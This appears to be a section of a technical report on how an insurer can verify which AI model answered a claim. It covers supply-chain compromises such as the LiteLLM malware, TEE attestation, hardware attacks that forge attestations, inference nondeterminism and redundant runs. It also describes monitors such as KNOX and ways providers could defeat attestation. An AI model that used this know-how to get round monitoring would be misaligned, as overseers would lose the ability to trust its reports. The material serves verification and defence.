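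**Reproducible builds** always produce the same bytes from the same source code and tools, so someone else can independently check a package by rebuilding it on a separate machine and comparing hashes. A rebuild without access to TanStack's contaminated store would have produced a different hash. To make builds reproducible, publishers have to remove incidental differences, such as build timestamps.

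**Pinning** means installing one exact version of a package or image, identified by its hash. Version names and tags are less safe because a publisher can sometimes attach an old tag to new content. The tool that checks signatures needs pinning too, and NVIDIA advises users to confirm the hash of the OpenSSF tool before relying on it.

These checks often miss the lowest layer of software. The driver that controls the graphics processor is normally installed on the host machine, outside the container. Serving software may also compile GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, after it starts, so they have no published hash to check against. This layer can change a model's answers even when the weights are correct, as happened with Anthropic's missing-token bug of 2025, which appeared in compiled code on Google's chips. A full specification should therefore include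 the driver, the compiler and their settings.

### The signed malware in LiteLLM

Version 1.107.0 of the LiteLLM gateway, a malicious release from October 2026, had a valid signature. LiteLLM (2026) states that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" it.

Singh's *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) identifies two harmful files in the package, one that stole credentials and one that gave the attackers a way back in. Python runs both automatically whenever it starts, so the malware was active even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that the container images also carried the malware. According to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the attackers used stolen login tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, both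 to submit the release and to approve it.

LiteLLM had already tightened its release process after an attack in March. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware in that attack had no matching release on GitHub because the attackers uploaded it straight to PyPI, the main Python package index. Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed the malware. FutureSearch noticed it only because a bug in it crashed an engineer's computer.

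Afterwards, the company separated testing from release, stopped using long-lived passwords to publish on PyPI and began signing its container images, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. These measures make it harder to bypass the official pipeline. But in October the attackers used the pipeline itself, so checking the signature or the builder's name would not have helped.

An independent rebuild would have revealed the malware in the October release only if the attackers had added it during the build. If it was already in the source code, the rebuild would have contained it too.

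Pinning an earlier version by its hash would have kept the malware out, and so would a waiting period. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the March attack, recommends setting installation tools to ignore packages less than, for example, three days old. The October release disappeared from PyPI well within that time. Urgent security fixes need an exception, however, and waiting works only if someone examines new releases in the meantime.

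Many users do neither. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in March and estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. PyPI says the exposure lasted two hours and 32 minutes, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000. The official container image was unaffected in March because it used pinned packages.

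In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived certificates. But an attacker who controls a project's release pipeline can still get a certificate in the project's name, as the TanStack attackers did.

### Limits of checking before loading

A signature identifies who published a file, but the file can still be harmful. Pearcy gives the example of SolarWinds, whose network-management software had a backdoor that stayed hidden for months, partly because the software had a valid certificate. He recommends scanning models for malicious code as well as checking signatures. Such a scan can find code hidden in a model file, but a backdoor trained into the weights is much harder to detect.

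A check at load time also cannot detect later changes. An intruder can change the weights in memory, or a hardware fault can flip a bit in them, without altering the signed files on disk. The provider could verify one model and then serve another. The insurer cannot see any of this, because the check runs on the provider's machine and the provider reports the result. If the insurer is not to rely on the provider's report, the machine needs hardware that can measure the loaded software and sign the measurement with a key the provider cannot access.

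## How can hardware vouch for the software that is running?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including software that the machine's owner controls. The processor also contains a signing key that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. It uses this key to sign an attestation, which is a statement of which software it loaded, and a verifier anywhere can check the signature.

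On servers, a TEE usually protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor, the program that manages the server's virtual machines, can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its data. If the insurer's provider ran the model this way, the insurer could check what was running without having to trust the provider's account.

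### From start-up to the release of a key

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads an operating system, which loads the serving program, and any stage could tamper with the next. To leave evidence of tampering, each stage hashes the code and configuration of the next before handing over control, and the processor adds the result to a hash chain like the one for a streamed reply. The chain's final value is the measurement. Software can add to the chain but cannot choose its value, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the evidence that it loaded.

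Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this to a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. A verifier checks the agency's machine as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The processor signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
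4. It compares the measurement with a reference value that it trusts.

A matching measurement can also control access to data. The provider can store its weights encrypted and keep the key on a separate server, which releases it only to a machine whose measurement matches. A client can likewise encrypt its request so that only the attested software can read it. Suppose the provider adds "approve when in doubt" to the hidden system prompt. If the prompt is among the measured files, the measurement will no longer match, and the insurer's software will not send the claim.

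The comparison is only as reliable as the reference value. In Bicakci's design, the agency signs a list of approved hashes, covering the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the serving program, and enters the list in a transparency log when it adopts the policy. The agency then can't quietly change its definition of the approved system. But an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. Somebody also has to know what the approved software does. If the provider publishes its source code and uses reproducible builds, an auditor can read the code, rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement.

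### Extending the chain to a graphics processor

Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. NVIDIA introduced a confidential-computing mode with its H100. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of that mode, the GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both use it to derive the keys that encrypt their traffic. The analysis also describes how the GPU produces its own attestation and signs it with a key derived from identities built into the silicon. A verifier who follows the certificates can confirm that NVIDIA made the chip and that confidential mode is on, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design that combines protected processors and GPUs.

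A verifier also needs to know that the two attestations come from the same machine. Otherwise, a provider might present a genuine GPU attestation from one machine alongside a genuine processor attestation from another. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about language models, includes the GPU's attestation in the evidence that the Intel processor signs.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 encrypts traffic to the main processor but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. A model that needs several H100s must therefore send data between them through the host, which is slower. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links, but sources disagree about whether it encrypts the memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists memory encryption as a new feature, whereas Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say the memory is protected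 by access controls but not encrypted.

Yin and Wang also found a gap in the attestation of Blackwell servers with several GPUs. A client who rents part of such a server can verify the processor and each GPU, but not the software that the host runs to route traffic between the GPUs, or that software's routing tables. This matters to the insurer if its model is too large for one GPU.

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But the server as a whole lost 13 to 27% of its throughput, because every transfer between the processor and the GPU takes a fixed time to set up, and transfers that would normally overlap have to queue. One scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one workload. Loading a model of about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the default program, but only 8.4 seconds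 with one Yin and Wang wrote for confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that confidential mode reduces the B200's performance by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard software. Part of the difference comes from how often the processor sends the GPU a command. In a test that imitated generating one token for each of eight requests, the processor sent about 181 commands, and confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long. With the commands bundled into one, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer.

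Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Both teams attribute most of the loss to software that was not written for confidential mode, so their results are compatible. A provider that switches the mode on should expect to lose a noticeable share of its capacity until it changes its software.

### Signing the output inside the TEE

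An attestation made at start-up doesn't contain any particular answer. To tie an answer to the attestation, the attested software has to sign the answer before it leaves the TEE.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system that does this with Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program. For each inference, it produces

Sign(H(*M*), H(*I*), H(*O*)),

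where *M* is the model, *I* the input and *O* the output. This resembles a signed receipt, but the provider can't use the key to sign whatever it likes. Only the measured program can request the signature, and an auditor can read that program's code to confirm that it signs an output only after running the model on the input.

A dishonest provider might present the right weights for hashing, then swap in a different file before the model loads. Laminator prevents this by hashing each file while reading it into memory, so the hash covers the same bytes that the model uses.

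Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on six small models, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, that classified census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds to sign each inference. For the smallest model, inference normally took less than one millisecond, so attestation made it take about 40 times as long.

They therefore tried a faster arrangement, in which the program creates a new key pair inside the TEE when it starts and the hardware attests to the public key once. The program then signs each result with the private key, which took 0.2 to 4.8 milliseconds. The total overhead was still 17 to 117%. (The paper's table prints these figures as 0.17 to 1.17%, but its timings show that they are ratios.) Most of the overhead came from rehashing the inputs, including the weights, for every inference. With the largest model, hashing took 97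 of the 102 extra milliseconds.

To check one of the insurer's labels under this arrangement, a verifier would work through the chain in order:

- The manufacturer's certificate shows that the attestation key belongs to a genuine processor.
- The attestation shows which software the processor loaded, and that this software holds the private key matching a given public key.
- The signature shows that the holder of that private key signed the hashes of this model, claim and label.

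*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses the same approach with language models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, on an Intel TDX server with an H100. It is meant to let regulators examine AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions such as sending emails. Inside the TEE, a monitor compares each action with a plan made from the user's original request, blocks any action that does not fit, and records the result in a hash chain. A single hardware signature on the end of the chain covers the whole run.

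A hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds, and an ordinary signature inside the TEE took about 0.1 milliseconds. KNOX hashes the weights only once, at the beginning. All its added work took less than 1% of the running time, in runs of about three seconds to nearly four minutes. This excludes the slowdown from running the model in a TEE, which the KNOX paper, citing earlier benchmarks, puts at under 7%.

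A measurement can also miss something important. KNOX restricts which parts of the operating system each agent may use, and sets these restrictions separately for every request. But its attestation describes the software the machine loaded at the start, so it doesn't directly show that the restrictions were in force. Duddu, Caulfield and He suggest adding the restrictions to the running measurement, but leave this to future work.

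In Bicakci's grant system, the signed record also includes separate hashes of the file the applicant submitted and the cleaned-up text the model read. An auditor can use these to check whether the agency left anything out. An insurer could do the same for a claimant who suspects somebody removed part of the repair estimate before the model saw it. Bicakci did not build the system or measure its cost.

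An auditor needs only the hash of the weights for these checks, so they also work for a closed model whose developer will not share the weights. However, the attestation only confirms that approved software is running. It would not expose either a fault in that software, such as a compiler error like the one behind Anthropic's missing-token bug, or a chip that miscalculates.

### What outsiders can check in existing systems

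Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some AI requests from iPhones and Macs since 2024, is unusually open to inspection. Apple enters the measurement of each production release in a public append-only log and publishes the matching software images, which researchers can run on a Mac. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement appears in the log. To handle requests with an unlisted version, Apple would have to defeat its own attestation hardware. The system is designed to keep requests private, though, and does not give users a signed record proving to a court what the model answered.

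Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. The phone checks an attestation before it sends any data. Google also had the security firm NCC Group review the system. Such a review gives outsiders an expert opinion on the system at one point in time, whereas a log with published images lets them examine each new release.

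Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure comes closer to what the insurer needs. According to Bicakci, the service's public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. The insurer could therefore detect a changed system prompt, which a hash of the weights would not reveal.

In 2025, Anthropic published a report on confidential inference, written with the security firm Pattern Labs. Bicakci describes the approach as extending attested inference to keep prompts and outputs private. The report sets out design principles and risks but does not present a running service that an outsider could verify.

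A client can verify a sound attestation and still be connected to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert its connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is now adding formal verification, or mathematical checking of the protocol, to its standards for attested connections.

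A diverted connection could expose the insurer's claims to a stranger. Signing the output inside the TEE would at least protect the label, because the compromised machine would not have the attested signing key.

### Attacks on the hardware

Everything above assumes that the provider cannot extract the processor's signing key or alter its measurements. Since October 2025, researchers have shown that both are possible on current servers.

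The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a false measurement. The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without TEE protection. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

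*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) disclosed an attack that needs $159 in parts, one brief visit to the server and control of its software. On Intel TDX, an attacker could start a virtual machine with a backdoor and obtain a valid attestation containing the measurement of a trusted one. A provider could use this to attest that it was running the large model specified in the contract while it ran a small one.

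The attack has a more limited effect on AMD's system, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD both replied that the attack is outside their threat models (the attacks a product is meant to withstand) because it requires physical access. The researchers see no simple software fix.

The manufacturers respond differently to attacks that work through software alone. One such attack, StackWarp, let someone who controlled a server run code inside virtual machines that AMD's system was supposed to protect. AMD had released updates for most of the affected processors by October 2025, before the researchers published the attack in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

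Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another software attack, Fabricked, in April 2026. It could forge AMD attestations without physical access, and it worked every time. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that AMD has issued firmware updates for this attack too. A verifier should therefore reject attestations from machines with outdated firmware, though this does not help against TEE.fail, which worked on updated machines.

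One argument for excluding physical attacks is that large cloud companies guard their buildings heavily. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at a Google data centre. It estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, so those guards are the main protection for the keys. De Meulemeester and colleagues respond that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list insiders, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways an attacker could reach a server.

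How much the insurer can rely on attestation depends on who owns the machine. If the provider rents a confidential server from a large cloud company, the provider has a motive to substitute a cheaper model but no physical access to the hardware. The cloud company has access but would gain little from the substitution. Cheating would require the two to cooperate, or a corrupt technician, so attestation is good evidence of which model ran. If the provider owns its servers, it can open them whenever it likes, and the $159 in parts needed to tamper with them is trivial next to the savings from running a smaller model.

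The insurer cannot tell from an attestation alone which of these situations it is in, because the attestation identifies the processor and software but not the building. It would need separate evidence of the location, such as a signed statement from the cloud company.

Designs built on TEEs share this weakness. KNOX does not cover physical attacks, and its paper says it cannot guarantee protection against the recent ones until manufacturers add defences. Bicakci recommends using TEEs from more than one manufacturer for important decisions. This would help against a flaw in one company's product, but much less against TEE.fail, which affected both Intel and AMD. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI at the point of use and found none adequate when a state with advanced capabilities runs the model.

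If the provider owns the machines, an insurer therefore needs evidence from outside the provider's building, such as a second run of the same claim on a computer the auditor controls.

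## Why do two honest runs of the same model give different outputs?

An auditor who re-runs a claim might expect the same model and input to produce the same answer. Often they don't, because computers round when they add, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Language models usually store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Just above 256, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart: 256, 258, 260. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the format cannot hold, and the rounding rule for ties turns it back into 256. As a result,

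(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Graphics processors usually store running totals in 32 bits, where the gaps between representable numbers are much smaller, but they round the results back to 16 bits between steps. A model does billions of additions for each token, so two honest runs can end with slightly different logits.

Usually this makes no difference, because one token is well ahead of the rest. But suppose the insurer sets the temperature to zero, so the server always picks the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding), and the logits for a claim are 20.07 for "pay" and 20.05 for "adjuster". Bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the server stores 20.125 and 20.0 and outputs "pay". If adding in a different order gives 20.05 and 20.07, the stored values swap and the claim goes to an adjuster.

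Yuan, Li and colleagues describe two runs of a model on the same question in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). In one run, the model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

In a longer answer, a changed token also affects every token after it. In their paper on *LLM-42*, a system for repeatable inference, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost none of the tokens at the same positions matched.

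At higher temperatures, two honest runs can pick different tokens even with the same sampling seed, because a rounding difference can change which token has the highest total of logit and noise when the top two totals are nearly equal.

### What changes the order of additions

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the differences don't come mainly from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, though this is a common explanation. The kernels that run a language model generally don't add numbers in the order they arrive, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

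The main cause is that the number of requests in a batch changes with traffic. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. In the example above, one core working from left to right gets 256. If one core holds the 256 while another adds 1 and 1, the total is 258. The insurer's label can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server.

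Serving software also switches between kernels depending on batch size. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, and 33 of its 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems changed.

Servers also process a prompt many tokens at a time but generate the answer one token at a time. Xin and colleagues point out that processing 100 prompt tokens and then generating 50 more groups the additions differently from processing all 150 at once. This affects auditors who check a finished answer by processing it in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again.

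A model too large for one GPU has another source of variation. Each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then combine their parts, so two GPUs group the numbers differently from four. In one common method, the order of addition also depends on a token's position in the batch.

The type of GPU also affects the output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that the manufacturer's library chooses different kernels for different GPUs. Most matrix arithmetic also runs on special circuits called tensor cores, whose rounding is undocumented and differs between generations. The researchers ran three small models on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 with identical software and greedy decoding. In bf16, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model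 and test.

Auditors can also mistake a change in the input for a difference between GPUs. In the researchers' experiment, one model's template inserted the current date into the system prompt, so runs on either side of midnight had different inputs. Because of this alone, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs until the researchers used the same date for every run.

The last source of variation is routing in mixture-of-experts models, not rounding. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert may take from one batch. If other customers' tokens have filled an expert, the insurer's token may go to a different expert or skip that step. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Vosti* that such limits make a result depend on other requests in the batch. Fixing the order of additions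 would not help, because different weights have processed the token.

### How much the outputs vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens.

Variation between runs can also change test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The standard deviation of its answer length on each problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. Accuracy varied this much partly because the test has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points.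 On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was about one point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text.

Cooper and colleagues found a simple way to estimate how often text will diverge. They measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below *x* is roughly *ρx*, where *ρ* lies between 0.06 and 0.17. If changing the GPU shifts the gap by Δ, a token flips only when the gap is smaller than Δ and the shift is in the right direction, which happens half the time. The chance *p* of a flip at one token, and the chance *P* that an answer of *L* tokens changes, are then about

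*p* ≈ ½*ρ*Δ and *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

In bf16 the median shift was 0.063, so with *ρ* = 0.1, the chance *p* that a given token changes is about 0.003. A one-token label would then change in about three claims per thousand, and a 500-token explanation in 79% of claims. The full version of this estimate, which uses the whole range of shifts, was typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates, but the insurer's claims may have more or fewer near-ties than the test problems.

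The formula also implies that extra precision makes flips rarer but never eliminates them, since a shift ten times smaller only makes them ten times rarer. With 32-bit arithmetic, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was about 0.00002, so a 500-token answer would still change about once in 2,000 cases.

### Making runs repeatable

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for greedy tests, but it doubles memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than storing everything in 32 bits. Like any gain in precision, LayerCast makes differences between runs rarer but does not eliminate them.

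**Batch-invariant kernels** remove one cause completely by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 answers were identical. SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, now offer modes based on this idea. The kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server with 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but about 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 had to use the slower kernels.

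Much of this overhead seems avoidable. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from switching between them. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that chooses kernels and fixes the few values through which the batch affects that choice. The auditor needs the same values to reproduce a result.

Another approach is to keep the batch shape constant. Most kernels process a request the same way wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch's total size doesn't change. *CoRun* (2026) therefore pads batches to repeatable sizes, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape.

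LLM-42 lets the server work at full speed and corrects the result afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, but holds them back from the client.
2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a pass of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if necessary, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, together with the token that the second pass chose at that point, and discards the rest.
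4. It replaces its stored intermediate values with those from the second pass and continues.

Each pass yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. The server checks only requests that need a repeatable answer. Checking longer stretches of text is more efficient but wastes more work after a mismatch. In one test, the server recomputed 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. The prototype still briefly pauses every request during a check, and it cannot reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation.

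None of these methods makes different types of GPU produce identical outputs. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to do this. It avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which follows a published standard that specifies every bit. It also splits and combines sums based only on the dimensions of the calculation, regardless of how many cores the chip has.

The linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, gave identical bits on all three GPUs. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, every response was the same. In the other, the responses to one problem out of more than a thousand diverged but reached the same final answer. They diverged because ReproFuse does not yet control the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

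A deterministic mode may not make every model's outputs repeatable. Qin and colleagues tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, the reuse of stored work, and whether the model generated a text or read it in one pass. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. One SGLang configuration matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons between generating a text and reading it, the comparison that matters most to an auditor. Qin and colleagues say these mismatches need not be bugs, since the modes may not guarantee matching results under all these conditions.

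They therefore wrote a precise definition. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both runs reach. Their serving program, Vosti, has machine-checked proofs that it meets this definition. One proof covers the scheduling of requests and the reuse of stored work, and another covers the kernels. Its results also matched in all 5,488 test comparisons across seven models.

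The proofs still assume that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected. They also don't show that the model's arithmetic is right. As Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition.

Integer arithmetic removes the problem. The sum 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order and on any chip, as long as the total fits in the available bits. But using it requires converting the model's weights to integers and replacing functions such as exponentials with agreed approximations. The result is a slightly different model, called an integer surrogate, which is mainly useful for cryptographic proofs. Ordinary 8-bit quantized models usually aren't integer surrogates, because they still use fractional scaling factors.

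The costs below come from different models and machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Where two runs match bit for bit | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant modes | Same GPU type, number of GPUs and software, for models that the mode handles fully | 24–36% lower throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model in SGLang; on four GPUs, up to 6.3 times the normal time per token in SGLang and 10.3 times in vLLM |
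| Detent | Same setup and fixed values; tested on four H100s | 4–17% more time per token |
| *BlockLock* | Same GPU, software and batch shape | 5.4–6.9% more time in vLLM |
| LLM-42 | Same GPU type and software | About 2% lower throughput with one repeatable request in 11; up to 11% of tokens recomputed when all requests are repeatable |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers on the A100, L40S and H100 | Matrix arithmetic typically 2.4 to 5.6 times slower than on tensor cores, but whole runs 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |
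| Vosti | One GPU, with fixed software and settings | Generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's |
| Integer arithmetic | Any hardware that follows the same integer rules | Depends on the conversion |

### Exact or tolerant comparison

If the provider and the auditor use the same fixed setup, the auditor can check whether the two outputs are identical. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosting service that works this way. Each request specifies the GPU type, the driver version, the hash of the software container, the sampling rules and the seed. The service also uses batch-invariant kernels and records the GPU type in its signed receipt. A re-run on matching hardware must then reproduce every byte, so one honest re-run can expose a false answer.

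The insurer could ask for the same arrangement. Its contract would have to specify the type and number of GPUs and the exact software. The provider would need to use a repeatable mode tested with that model, and the auditor would need the same hardware.

Otherwise, the comparison has to allow for rounding differences between honest runs. Suppose the provider uses H100s in ordinary bf16 mode and the auditor has an A100. Comparing whole texts would produce false alarms most of the time. The auditor should instead feed the provider's text to the reference implementation, which is the auditor's trusted copy of the model and serving code, and compare the scores token by token. Both runs then score each token after the same preceding text, so an early difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

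Suppose the provider returned "adjuster" at temperature zero. If the auditor's copy of the model scores "pay" at 20.07 and "adjuster" at 20.05, rounding could explain why the outputs differ. If the scores are 23 and 18, it almost certainly could not. The auditor has to set a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences between honest runs but narrow enough to catch a provider that substituted a cheaper model.

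Any tolerance gives a dishonest provider some freedom to choose the label it prefers in near-tied claims, since the auditor would accept either one. Exact comparison removes that freedom, but it usually requires both parties to run the same kernels on the same type of chip. A compiler fault like the one behind Anthropic's missing-token bug could then produce the same wrong answer in both runs, and the comparison would not reveal it.

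## When does comparing redundant runs or models catch an error?

Safety engineers often have two or three computers do the same job, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. An insurer could likewise send each claim to several copies of its model or to several different models. Assume for now that the provider is honest and the only danger is an accident, such as a faulty chip, a software bug or a mistake by the model. Redundancy can then catch an error if at least one copy or model avoids it.

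### Duplication, voting and lockstep

In **duplicate-and-compare**, two copies process the same input and a comparator checks whether their outputs match. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which copy to trust, so the system must stop or hand the decision to someone else. **Two-out-of-three voting** adds a third copy, which lets the system accept the majority answer and continue.

**Lockstep** applies duplicate-and-compare inside a processor: two cores execute the same instructions while a circuit continuously compares their results. One core often runs a few clock cycles behind the other, so a brief voltage drop hits them at different points in the program. For functions with the highest safety level, the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires redundant copies to differ in some way. According to Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023), manufacturers have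 often met this requirement with lockstep cores, but meeting it efficiently for neural networks, which need powerful accelerator chips, remains an open problem. *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) adds that two similar networks may not finish at exactly the same time, so the system must also synchronise them.

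Suppose each copy of the insurer's model gives a wrong label on 1% of claims, and the errors are independent. Two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two copies give the same wrong label. If wrong copies always choose the same wrong label, which is the worst case, the chance of failure with *p* = 0.01 is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

In a year with 100,000 claims, the insurer would get about 30 wrong labels instead of 1,000.

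Now suppose a tenth of each copy's errors have a cause that affects all three copies, which is a common-cause failure. All three are then wrong together on 0.1% of claims, and each is independently wrong on another 0.9%. The chance of failure becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × [3(0.009)²(0.991) + (0.009)³] ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

That is about 124 wrong labels a year. Five copies would reduce the number only to about 101, and no number of copies could bring it below 100. Once voting has removed most of the independent errors, the insurer gains more by making the copies differ from each other than by adding more of them.

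| What differs between runs | Errors that comparison can catch | Errors that can affect every run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time, on the same chip | Temporary hardware faults | Permanent defects in the chip |
| The chip | Temporary and permanent hardware faults | Software bugs, model errors |
| The chip and the serving software | Hardware faults and many software bugs | Errors in the weights or the specification |
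| Small changes to the input | Hardware faults and some model errors | Model errors that the changes do not affect |
| The model, chip and serving software | Hardware faults, many software bugs and some model errors | Mistakes that the models have in common |

None of these arrangements helps if the input is wrong. If somebody types $20,000 instead of $2,000 into the repair estimate, every copy receives the same mistake.

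### Silent data corruption

Running identical copies on separate chips works well for catching silent data corruption, because a healthy chip is unlikely to repeat a defective chip's error. This corruption is rare on any one chip but regularly affects companies with large fleets. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that finds defective GPUs by repeating the exact training work that went wrong. The system has dealt with 40 incidents in production, and the researchers found that standard hardware tests miss some of these faults.

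*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured how often known defective chips make mistakes, which Meta's rate of one fault per thousand devices does not show. Defective machine-learning accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 45 days per chip. The same chips tended to fail again.

Some older figures come from training runs. *Silent data corruption*, a collection of technical notes, records six incidents in 54 days on about 16,000 of Meta's H100 GPUs, while Google reported one "every week or two". Alibaba found 361 defective parts per million, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*. These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

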